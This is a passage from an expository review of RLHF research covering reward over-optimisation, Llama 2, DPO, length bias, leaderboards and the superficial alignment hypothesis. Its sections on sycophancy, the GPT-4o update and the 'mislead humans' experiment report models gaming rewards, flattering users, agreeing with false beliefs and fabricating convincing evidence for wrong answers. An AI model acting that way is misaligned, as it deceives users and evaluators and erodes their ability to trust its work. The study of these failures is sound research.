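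These experiments leave out the mistakes real labellers make, which a policy can also learn to exploit, because the gold model is right by definition. The gold model and the small reward models also came from the same family, so they may share weaknesses that human judges would notice.

### Llama 2's five rounds

One remedy for over-optimisation is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. If a developer splits the same total distance d into k rounds and fits a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gold reward of β × d × ln k. With β = 0.1, d = 7.4 and five rounds, the gain is about 1.2 (0.1 × 7.4 × 1.61). This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

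Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether new comparisons help. They updated their policies roughly every week and used the updated policies to collect more data. They then compared two 52-billion-parameter policies trained on equal numbers of comparisons, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the one whose data came partly from newer policies.

Meta used the same approach on a much larger scale to train Llama 2-Chat, as *Llama 2* (2023) describes. It began with SFT on 27,540 carefully written examples. Researchers then checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's answers were often as good as the human ones, so Meta spent more of its labelling effort on comparisons. It eventually collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 22 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues had for summaries.

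Labellers wrote a prompt, compared answers from two versions of the model and recorded how strongly they preferred one. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It also added a margin m to the usual loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m).

The margin was larger when the labeller expressed a stronger preference. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher, the ordinary loss is 0.31. A margin of 1 raises the loss to 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart. The helpfulness reward model agreed with labellers on 81% of the pairs where they found one answer significantly better, but on only 55% of those where they could hardly tell the difference. Accuracy rose with model size and was still rising with more data when collection ended.

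Comparisons arrived in weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. For the first four, the 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned it on the one the reward model scored highest, adding PPO only after the fourth version. Meta trained the smaller models on the largest model's selected answers, so they also benefited from its scale.

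Version 3 trained only on answers from version 2 and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta largely fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

The final model's measured advantage over ChatGPT depended on the judge. Meta's own reward models scored every version from the third onwards above ChatGPT more than half the time, for both helpfulness and safety. With GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, the last version won more than 60% of the time. Human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in 36% of helpfulness comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called 31.5% a tie. They therefore found the two about equal, on roughly 4,000 prompts that included no programming or reasoning.

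Llama 2 is good evidence that repeated rounds of feedback can keep improving a model, but the cause is hard to isolate because the later versions also had more comparisons, better reward models and, at the end, a different training algorithm.

### Smaller gains for larger policies

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether a larger policy gains more from feedback. It used GLM models from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, with about 9 billion, 32 billion and 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, reinforcement learning raised the average score on three reasoning tests by 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter policy but only 1.9 points for the 200-billion-parameter policy.

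For chat, the reward model learned from human preferences, while for mathematics and programming it learned from labels of whether each answer was correct. About 60% of the data came from mathematics and programming, so the experiment mainly measured ability on tasks with right answers. Its results may not apply to training on human preferences alone.

More computation soon stopped helping. The table gives test scores for the 9-billion-parameter policy after PPO, with different reward models and numbers of answers sampled per prompt.

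| Training | MATH | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9B reward model, 4 answers | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 9B reward model, 16 answers | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32B reward model, 4 answers | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
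| 32B reward model, 16 answers | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

With the larger reward model, sampling four times as many answers raised the average by only 0.1 points. Scores on MMLU, which depends heavily on knowledge from pretraining, fell slightly in every case. More prompts didn't help much either. Over a run with more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but most test scores improved quickly and then levelled off.

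The larger reward model was better for reasoning, but the smaller one gave better results on AlignBench, a test of general chat in Chinese. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have fitted noise in people's preferences. If so, inconsistent human labels would limit how much extra pretraining can improve a reward model.

### Final quality and the gain from feedback

A larger policy can gain less from feedback than a smaller one and still score higher. If one policy improves from 40 to 44.4 points and a larger one improves from 60 to 61.9, feedback has added less than half as much to the larger policy, but it still finishes 17.5 points ahead. Gao and colleagues' two policies followed this pattern, which is also consistent with Stiennon and colleagues' finding that the larger of two models trained with feedback produced the best summaries.

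Bai and colleagues seem to have found the opposite on benchmarks, where RLHF hurt their small models and helped their large ones. Different starting points probably explain part of the difference. Bai and colleagues compared their policies with base models, which often respond badly to a plain question, so learning to answer at all could raise a large model's score. Hou and colleagues started from SFT models that could already answer. The two experiments also covered mostly different model sizes. Bai and colleagues' models that lost accuracy had about 3 billion parameters or fewer, while Hou and colleagues' smallest model had 9 billion.

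The reward model's size also matters. In some of Anthropic's experiments, the reward model grew along with the policy, but Hou and colleagues kept its size fixed as the policy grew. A 32-billion-parameter reward model may find few mistakes in the answers of a 200-billion-parameter policy. But this can't fully explain why larger policies gained less, because they also gained less when Hou and colleagues used a 200-billion-parameter reward model.

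Pretraining and feedback reinforce each other most clearly through the reward model. With four answers per prompt, the 9-billion-parameter policy gained an average of 2.8 points with the larger reward model and 1.6 points with the smaller one. A larger policy starts out better and usually ends up better, but there is little evidence that it gains more from the same feedback.

### More prompts and more comparisons

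Simply adding data helped even less at ByteDance. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added 5 million new prompts to an existing set of 1 million, and overall scores did not improve. Performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

The reward model scored answers to about 90% of the new prompts above 0.5, which supposedly meant they were better than the reference answers. Shen and colleagues read the answers and found that many were worse and contained patterns that merely raised the score. They therefore kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, after adjusting the scores for the type of task. They also trained on programming first, then added mathematics, then everything else, because programming tests and known answers are harder to exploit than a model of human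 preferences.

On the harder of two test sets, these changes raised the overall score from 23.9 to 25.1 for a model with about 25 billion parameters and from 34.0 to 35.4 for one with about 150 billion. The selection of prompts accounted for 1.1 points of the larger model's 1.4-point improvement. Using a fifth or half of the new prompts instead of a tenth made the results worse. Human evaluators' overall score for the larger model rose from 64.4 to 67.6.

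The improvement was about the same at both sizes. This is compatible with Hou and colleagues' finding, because ByteDance measured improvement over ordinary RLHF, while Hou and colleagues measured improvement over SFT. Better data can help a large model as much as a small one even if RLHF as a whole helps it less. Shen and colleagues also found that RLHF did only about as well as having the SFT model write five answers and keeping the one the reward model scored highest.

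The number of comparisons has diminishing returns too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a rule for the best achievable gain:

gain ∝ √min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Whichever of ln M and K is smaller limits the gain, so a developer with few comparisons should keep the policy close to its starting model.

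The logic resembles choosing the best item from a list. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of m random answers is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above average when m is large. Comparing every pair among m answers takes about m²/2 comparisons, so M comparisons can rank about √(2M) answers. More comparisons allow a longer list, but the quality of the best item rises very slowly. If the gain is exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases it by only about 40%.

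Aouad and colleagues tested this with reward models of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human labellers. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain and one based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two. Curves that grow much faster fitted badly. The researchers used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy. The result is strong evidence of diminishing returns in an idealised setting, but the exact formula may not apply to real RLHF.

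### Labels from AI models

Llama 2 needed over a million human comparisons, and a large language model can supply labels far more cheaply. Anthropic introduced an influential version of this idea, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. Developers write a short list of principles and prompt a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to them, then fine-tune it on the revised answers. Next, a model uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replace human judgements about harm. A reward model learns from these choices and from human comparisons of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

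Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels more directly in *RLAIF* (2023). They trained two summarisation policies, one on human comparisons and the other on a language model's. People preferred the human-feedback policy's summaries to the SFT model's 73% of the time, and the AI-feedback policy's 71% of the time. Neither policy had an advantage when people compared the two directly, so AI labels were evidently an adequate substitute for human ones on this task.

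In Meta's data, an AI judge seems to be a decent but imperfect predictor of what people prefer. GPT-4, with no training on Meta's comparisons, agreed with labellers on 58.6% of pairs in the helpfulness test. It did better than the other public reward models Meta tried, but worse than Meta's own helpfulness reward model, which agreed on 63.2%. AI labels also cannot correct the labelling model's own mistakes, and collecting more labels will reproduce those mistakes more consistently.

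A model can also supply the prompts. Bai and colleagues had a large model write 369,000 prompts, giving it about ten good human questions at a time as examples. Policies learned about as efficiently from these as from the crowdworkers' prompts.

### Training directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the comparisons but does without a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π*, gives the reward, with β again as the penalty weight and π₀ as the starting model:

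r(x, y) = β × ln[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β × ln Z(x).

Every policy is therefore the best possible one for some reward. DPO puts this expression into the reward model's loss, with the policy being trained in place of π*. The term with Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels:

loss = −ln σ(β × ln[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β × ln[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)]).

As before, y₁ is the answer the labeller chose and y₂ is the other. Training starts with π equal to π₀, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the other, the difference is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. Because the loss depends only on the difference, it can also fall when both answers become less probable, as long as the probability of the rejected answer falls by a larger factor.

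DPO needs less computing power than PPO. PPO usually needs four models during training: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value function. DPO needs only the first two, and the policy doesn't have to write new answers during training. Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) used both methods for the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM. In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, they report that PPO on a 32-billion-parameter model took at least eight servers, each with eight powerful graphics processors, for two or three days.

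DPO's drawback is that it usually learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models or earlier versions, while PPO uses scores for answers the model writes during training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. Better preference data had a larger effect, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. A small loss in quality may be acceptable in exchange for simpler training, and Meta, which had used PPO for Llama 2, chose DPO for Llama 3.

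Removing the reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold rewards and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so a larger pretrained model is likely to learn more than a preference for long answers from the comparisons it is trained on.

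## What preference scores miss, 2022 to 2026

Most of the evidence for RLHF comes from win rates, and a model can win more comparisons without giving better answers. People may choose an answer because it is long or agrees with them, or because they missed a mistake in it. Judges also see only one answer from each model at a time, so a win rate doesn't measure whether a model gives nearly everyone the same answer.

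### Longer answers

In Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, length explained about a third of the feedback model's lead over supervised training. Singhal, Xu and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that length could explain much more. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three public sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions, upvotes on technical questions, and automatically generated preferences between chat replies.

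Rewards and answer length both rose in every case. To see how much of the increase in reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers by length, in bands 20 tokens wide, and measured how much the reward rose within each band. Suppose that 100-token answers score 1 and 200-token answers score 2, both before and after training. A policy that switches from 100-token to 200-token answers doubles its reward, even though answers of each length score the same as before. On the general questions, nearly all of the improvement came from this shift to longer answers.

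| Training data | Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Win rate over SFT, ordinary PPO | Win rate over SFT, PPO rewarding only length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Chat | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The last column comes from a second experiment, which replaced the reward model with a simple rule that gave the highest reward to answers of a set length. The resulting policies beat the SFT model about as often as policies trained with the reward model did.

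Language models judged the answers and may have favoured long ones, but this can't be the whole explanation. On the general questions, the policy with the length rule won 56% of the time with answers that averaged 118 tokens, while the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of the time and averaged 141 tokens. The length rule also did worse without a KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition and padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers by adding description. Some of the longer answers may therefore have been more informative.

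The reward models were the main source of the bias toward longer answers. When the researchers balanced the general questions so that people preferred the shorter answer as often as the longer one, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. It had evidently learned little from those comparisons except length. The reward model for the technical questions had learned something besides length, since its accuracy fell from 70% to 62% but stayed well above chance.

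Rescaling the rewards during training cut the average answer to a general question from 230 tokens to 128, and judges liked the shorter answers about as much. In chat, however, the same change reduced the win rate against ordinary PPO to 41%, and no remedy worked in all three settings. The models were small and their reward models fairly inaccurate, so the figures probably overstate the role of length in the best current assistants. But they do show that a win rate not corrected for length is weak evidence of better answers.

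### Agreement with the user

A model may also win comparisons by telling people what they already believe, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five chat assistants they tested, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama 2's accuracy could fall by as much as 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on an argument or poem if the user claimed to have written it.

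Sharma and colleagues tested whether human comparisons reward sycophancy by having GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features, and it was right about 71% of the time. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win, so the comparisons rewarded both qualities, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

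The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, had a similar weakness. In a test on 266 misconceptions, it scored a persuasive sycophantic reply, which agreed with the misconception, above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

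Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to work out when training makes this worse. In a simple case, the starting model agrees with a user's false belief in a share p of its answers, and each of these has a reward g points higher than any correction. The best policy then agrees in a share

p × e^(g/β) / (p × e^(g/β) + 1 − p)

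of its answers, where β is the penalty weight. If p is 20%, g is 1 and β is 0.5, sycophancy rises from 20% to 65%. If p is only 1%, it rises to 7%, so a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs to begin with is much safer. If the reward model favours corrections, g is negative and training reduces sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. For each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Deducting points for agreement with false beliefs would prevent the increase. In the example above, deducting 1 point would keep sycophancy at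 20%. But a developer would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the problem is worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. Anthropic's crowdworkers and Meta's labellers for Llama 2 both worked this way. Nobody appears to have tested the idea directly.

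However, human feedback is not the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the claim reduced the model's preference for the right answer.

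Measuring how much a claim reduces the right answer's lead is more informative than counting changed answers. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and the suggested one 0.1, the lead, measured as the log of their ratio, is ln 8, or about 2.1. A claim that reduces this lead by 1.5 leaves the answer unchanged, but the same claim would overturn a lead of 1. An assistant may therefore change fewer answers than its base model only because it was more certain before seeing the claim.

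Yao and colleagues found that two kinds of sycophancy arise at different stages. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claims than to those of an unreliable source. This is a sensible way to predict human text, in which professors are more often right about their subjects. The second kind, giving up an answer when the user merely objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained version. Some of those versions had only SFT, so preference training can't be the only source of this behavior, although the example answers used for SFT may have come from models trained on preferences.

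Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research of this kind does not measure whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. This objection is stronger for opinions and feedback on writing, where a supportive reply may be appropriate, than for cases where a model abandons a correct answer because someone asked whether it was sure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

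OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces ChatGPT's sycophancy partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. OpenAI believed that this reward and several other changes, including a different use of the model's memory of past conversations, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI described this as an early assessment and gave no figures to separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

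Preference scores also failed to catch the problem before release. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automatic tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and trusted the users' response. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users may give a pleasant reply a thumbs-up before the harm from its bad advice appears.

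This episode is good evidence that optimising for users' immediate approval can make a model worse. It is weaker evidence against ordinary RLHF, in which paid labellers follow written instructions and often judge replies to other people's prompts. OpenAI's account also implies that a well-chosen reward can limit sycophancy. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a release over behavioural problems even if users' ratings were good.

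### Wrong answers that look right

People can reward correct answers only if they can recognise them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on imperfect judgements makes mistakes harder to spot. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

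For the questions, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO against two reward models. The "specific" reward model was trained on human judgements of arguments about such passages, and the "general" one on votes from the public website Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

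The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They did not know which model had produced each answer, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
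| Questions, specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the models' accuracy. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original, so lack of effort doesn't explain the gap. The trained models made fewer obvious mistakes, invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs were also harder to read. One of these passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, while an incorrect program from the original model failed the evaluator's first test despite passing 58% of the full set.

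Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code and found serious problems, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Neither reward model for the questions was given the passage. The policy was given only the passage's opening, which in about 86% to 88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer. The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised one, so sounding persuasive was nearly the only way to earn a higher reward.

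Chandna and colleagues supplied full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. When they repeated the training with the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

In a further run, they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, so the policy received only the opening of each passage and the reward model received none of it. Accuracy stayed near chance. The missing text therefore explains why the original policy learned so little. It may not fully explain the misleading arguments, because even in this run accuracy did not fall as the reward rose.

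Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, arguing that cutting long inputs is common in practice and that real labellers with little time can't check a long document either. That is true of some labelling, but the original paper did not mention the missing passages and presented its training as standard. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and they reran only one of the three settings. The cuts affected about a third of the programming problems, so the programming result may be more reliable, although its reward came from tests rather than people.

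The experiment is best read as evidence of what happens when wrong answers can earn the same reward as right ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly as a check, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often, which supports this reading.

### Variety

RLHF can also make a model's answers more alike. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT and RLHF versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on summaries and general instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

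RLHF gave better results on both tasks, including on kinds of input the models had not trained on. Models trained on Reddit posts all did worse on news articles by similar amounts, so RLHF kept its lead but did not adapt better. Its advantage was clearer on instructions with several steps, where its performance dropped less than that of SFT. These instructions differed most from the training data, which may help explain why chat assistants cope well with users' unusual requests.

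To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues had each model summarize each of 500 posts 16 times. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike, both in wording and on an automatic measure of meaning. A third measure, which counts how often sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no clear difference. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike after RLHF.

RLHF can be expected to cause some loss of variety, since it shifts probability towards the answers that score best. A stronger KL penalty should in theory limit the loss, but in experiments by Kirk and colleagues it reduced both quality and variety, and they have no explanation for this.

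The researchers found no meaningful difference in variety when the models followed general instructions. They suspect that their measures, which suit short texts, do not work well on long answers. The result for summaries may therefore not apply to chat. However, Sui's comparison of models with professional writers is consistent with the summary result, since the gap in predictability between human and model sentences was wider after post-training.

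A loss of variety matters little to a user who wants one good summary, but more to someone who wants twenty ideas for a story, or to a teacher whose whole class asks a model for help with the same essay.

### Public rankings

Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project in 2023, ranks models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. Unlike Ouyang and colleagues' labellers, these voters write the prompts themselves and know what they want.

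The site converts votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, on the scale that chess players use. If model A's rating is higher than model B's by some gap, then

A's expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

With a gap of 100 points, voters would prefer the higher-rated model 1 / (1 + 0.56), or 64%, of the time. With a gap of 50 points, that falls to 57%, so they would prefer the lower-rated model 43% of the time. Small gaps may also be due to chance. As *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (2024) explains, a model's rank is one plus the number of models that are statistically better than it, so several models can share first place.

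Voters may favour long answers or those with many headings, lists and bold words. In 2024 the operators added a correction that estimates the effect of these features on votes together with the models' ratings. Suppose model A leads another model by 100 points, which is 0.58 on the scale of reward gaps, and its longer answers account for 0.20 of that 0.58. The corrected gap is 0.38, or about 65 points, and the expected win rate falls from 64% to 59%. The correction can't distinguish padding from useful detail, and it doesn't adjust for flattery or convincing mistakes.

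*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised the site for letting some developers privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Picking the best of many results can raise a rating by luck alone. If a developer tests ten equally good versions and chance typically shifts each rating by 10 points, the highest will be about 15 points too high on average. New votes after release would gradually remove this error, but the developer may also have found the version that best suits the site's voters, and that advantage would remain.

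The site also showed models from the large closed developers more often and removed fewer of them, which gave those developers more data on what voters like. According to the excerpt in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the critics concluded that this led to "overfitting to Arena-specific dynamics rather than general model quality". They acknowledged that running such a site is hard and the problems may have built up gradually. They sent the operators their recommendations before publishing.

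The operators disputed the charge of unfairness, saying that any developer could submit models for testing, so one that submitted more was not getting special treatment. They also saw no point in publishing scores for unreleased models, which the public could not try. These replies address the complaint about access better than the statistical one, because choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if every developer can do it.

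*Why machines will still not rule the world* goes further and argues that such rankings measure how persuasive typical users find answers, not how well models perform in long and consequential tasks. It is largely right that the rankings don't measure performance in such tasks, since most votes follow a short exchange. But the faults in testing and sampling mainly affect comparisons between developers, and do not show that voters cannot recognise a more useful answer.

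### Trials of people at work

Randomised trials avoid some of these problems by measuring what people accomplish with a model. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and short reports. A randomly chosen half gained access to ChatGPT. This group took about 40% less time than the others, and graders from the same occupations rated their work about 18% higher in quality.

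This is good evidence that an early version of ChatGPT was useful for short professional writing. It does not measure the contribution of RLHF, because the comparison group had no chatbot. To measure that, the comparison group would need to use the same model trained with SFT alone.

People can also misjudge how much a model helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the research organisation METR had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools for each task. The programmers took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed, but afterwards estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster. A survey of their preferences would therefore have been misleading about speed, though they may have valued the tools for other reasons, such as less tiring work.

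The slowdown METR measured in early 2025 is out of date, because coding models have improved greatly since then. METR's 2026 follow-up suggested a speed-up, but METR could not reliably estimate its size, partly because many programmers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI.

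## Whether later training adds ability or brings out what pretraining left, 2023 to 2026

Trials like these compare people with and without a finished assistant, so they can't show whether post-training gave the model new abilities or only made it use what it had learned in pretraining. To find out, researchers have to test the same model before and after post-training on tasks with right answers.

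### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

For GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI compared the base model with the RLHF version on the multiple-choice sections of a set of academic and professional exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%, a negligible difference.

On 5,214 prompts from users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, labellers preferred GPT-4's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, 70.2% of the time. But both models had been trained with RLHF, and GPT-4 had a much stronger base model, so the win rate doesn't measure what feedback added.

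RLHF also made GPT-4's probabilities less reliable. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability are right, and likewise at every other level. On a sample of MMLU questions, the average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 after RLHF. Pretraining tends to produce accurate probabilities because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes, which a reward for answers that people like does not do.

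The exam result suggests that GPT-4 got its knowledge from pretraining. But a multiple-choice question only requires the model to pick a letter, so these exams are a poor test of whether post-training can improve how a model works through a long problem.

### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed a general version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, later training should need only a small number of examples.

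The researchers tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on exactly 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 pairs from sources such as the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for stories, and wrote most of the rest themselves in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant. The set totaled about 750,000 tokens. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts.

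| Opponent | LIMA's answer equal or better |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, with RLHF) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's answer outright 57% of the time. LIMA still did well for a model fine-tuned on only a thousand examples. The researchers also read 50 of its answers and judged half of them excellent, while six failed to do what the prompt asked.

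Further tests on a 7-billion-parameter model indicated that variety and quality mattered more than quantity. Training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers did not improve ChatGPT's helpfulness scores for the model, while filtering out the weaker answers raised them by half a point on a six-point scale. Without any example conversations in its training data, LIMA failed at 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 examples, it failed at 1 of 46. A model could hardly learn to converse from so few examples unless it had already learned most of what conversation requires.

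The comparison between LIMA and text-davinci-003 is weaker evidence about RLHF because they had different base models. When Ouyang and colleagues started from the same base model, their labellers clearly preferred the version with reinforcement learning to the SFT version. LIMA was also less dependable than commercial assistants. It responded safely to only 6 of 10 malicious prompts, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample could produce a weak answer.

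*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes URIAL, a 2024 method that gets a base model to follow instructions without further training. The user puts an explanation of the task and a few examples before each request. The model's parameters don't change, so any ability it shows must come from pretraining and the prompt.

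### More data keeps helping with harder tasks

In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert objects to the hypothesis. He agrees that a few thousand examples can greatly change a model's style and raise its scores on tests of chat, but argues that those gains often do not carry over to harder tasks, where more data keeps helping. In one project, mathematics scores were still improving after fine-tuning on 14.3 million examples.

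*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested the claim on such tasks. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on 1,000 examples of a particular task, either school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The copies trained on task examples did far better on their tasks. If fine-tuning taught only how to talk to users, both kinds of examples should have helped about equally.

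The benefit of more examples can be narrow, however. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on between 50,000 and 400,000 mathematics examples. As the number of examples increased, the model's accuracy in mathematics kept rising, but its accuracy on other kinds of reasoning, such as questions about tables or computer code, fluctuated and sometimes fell.

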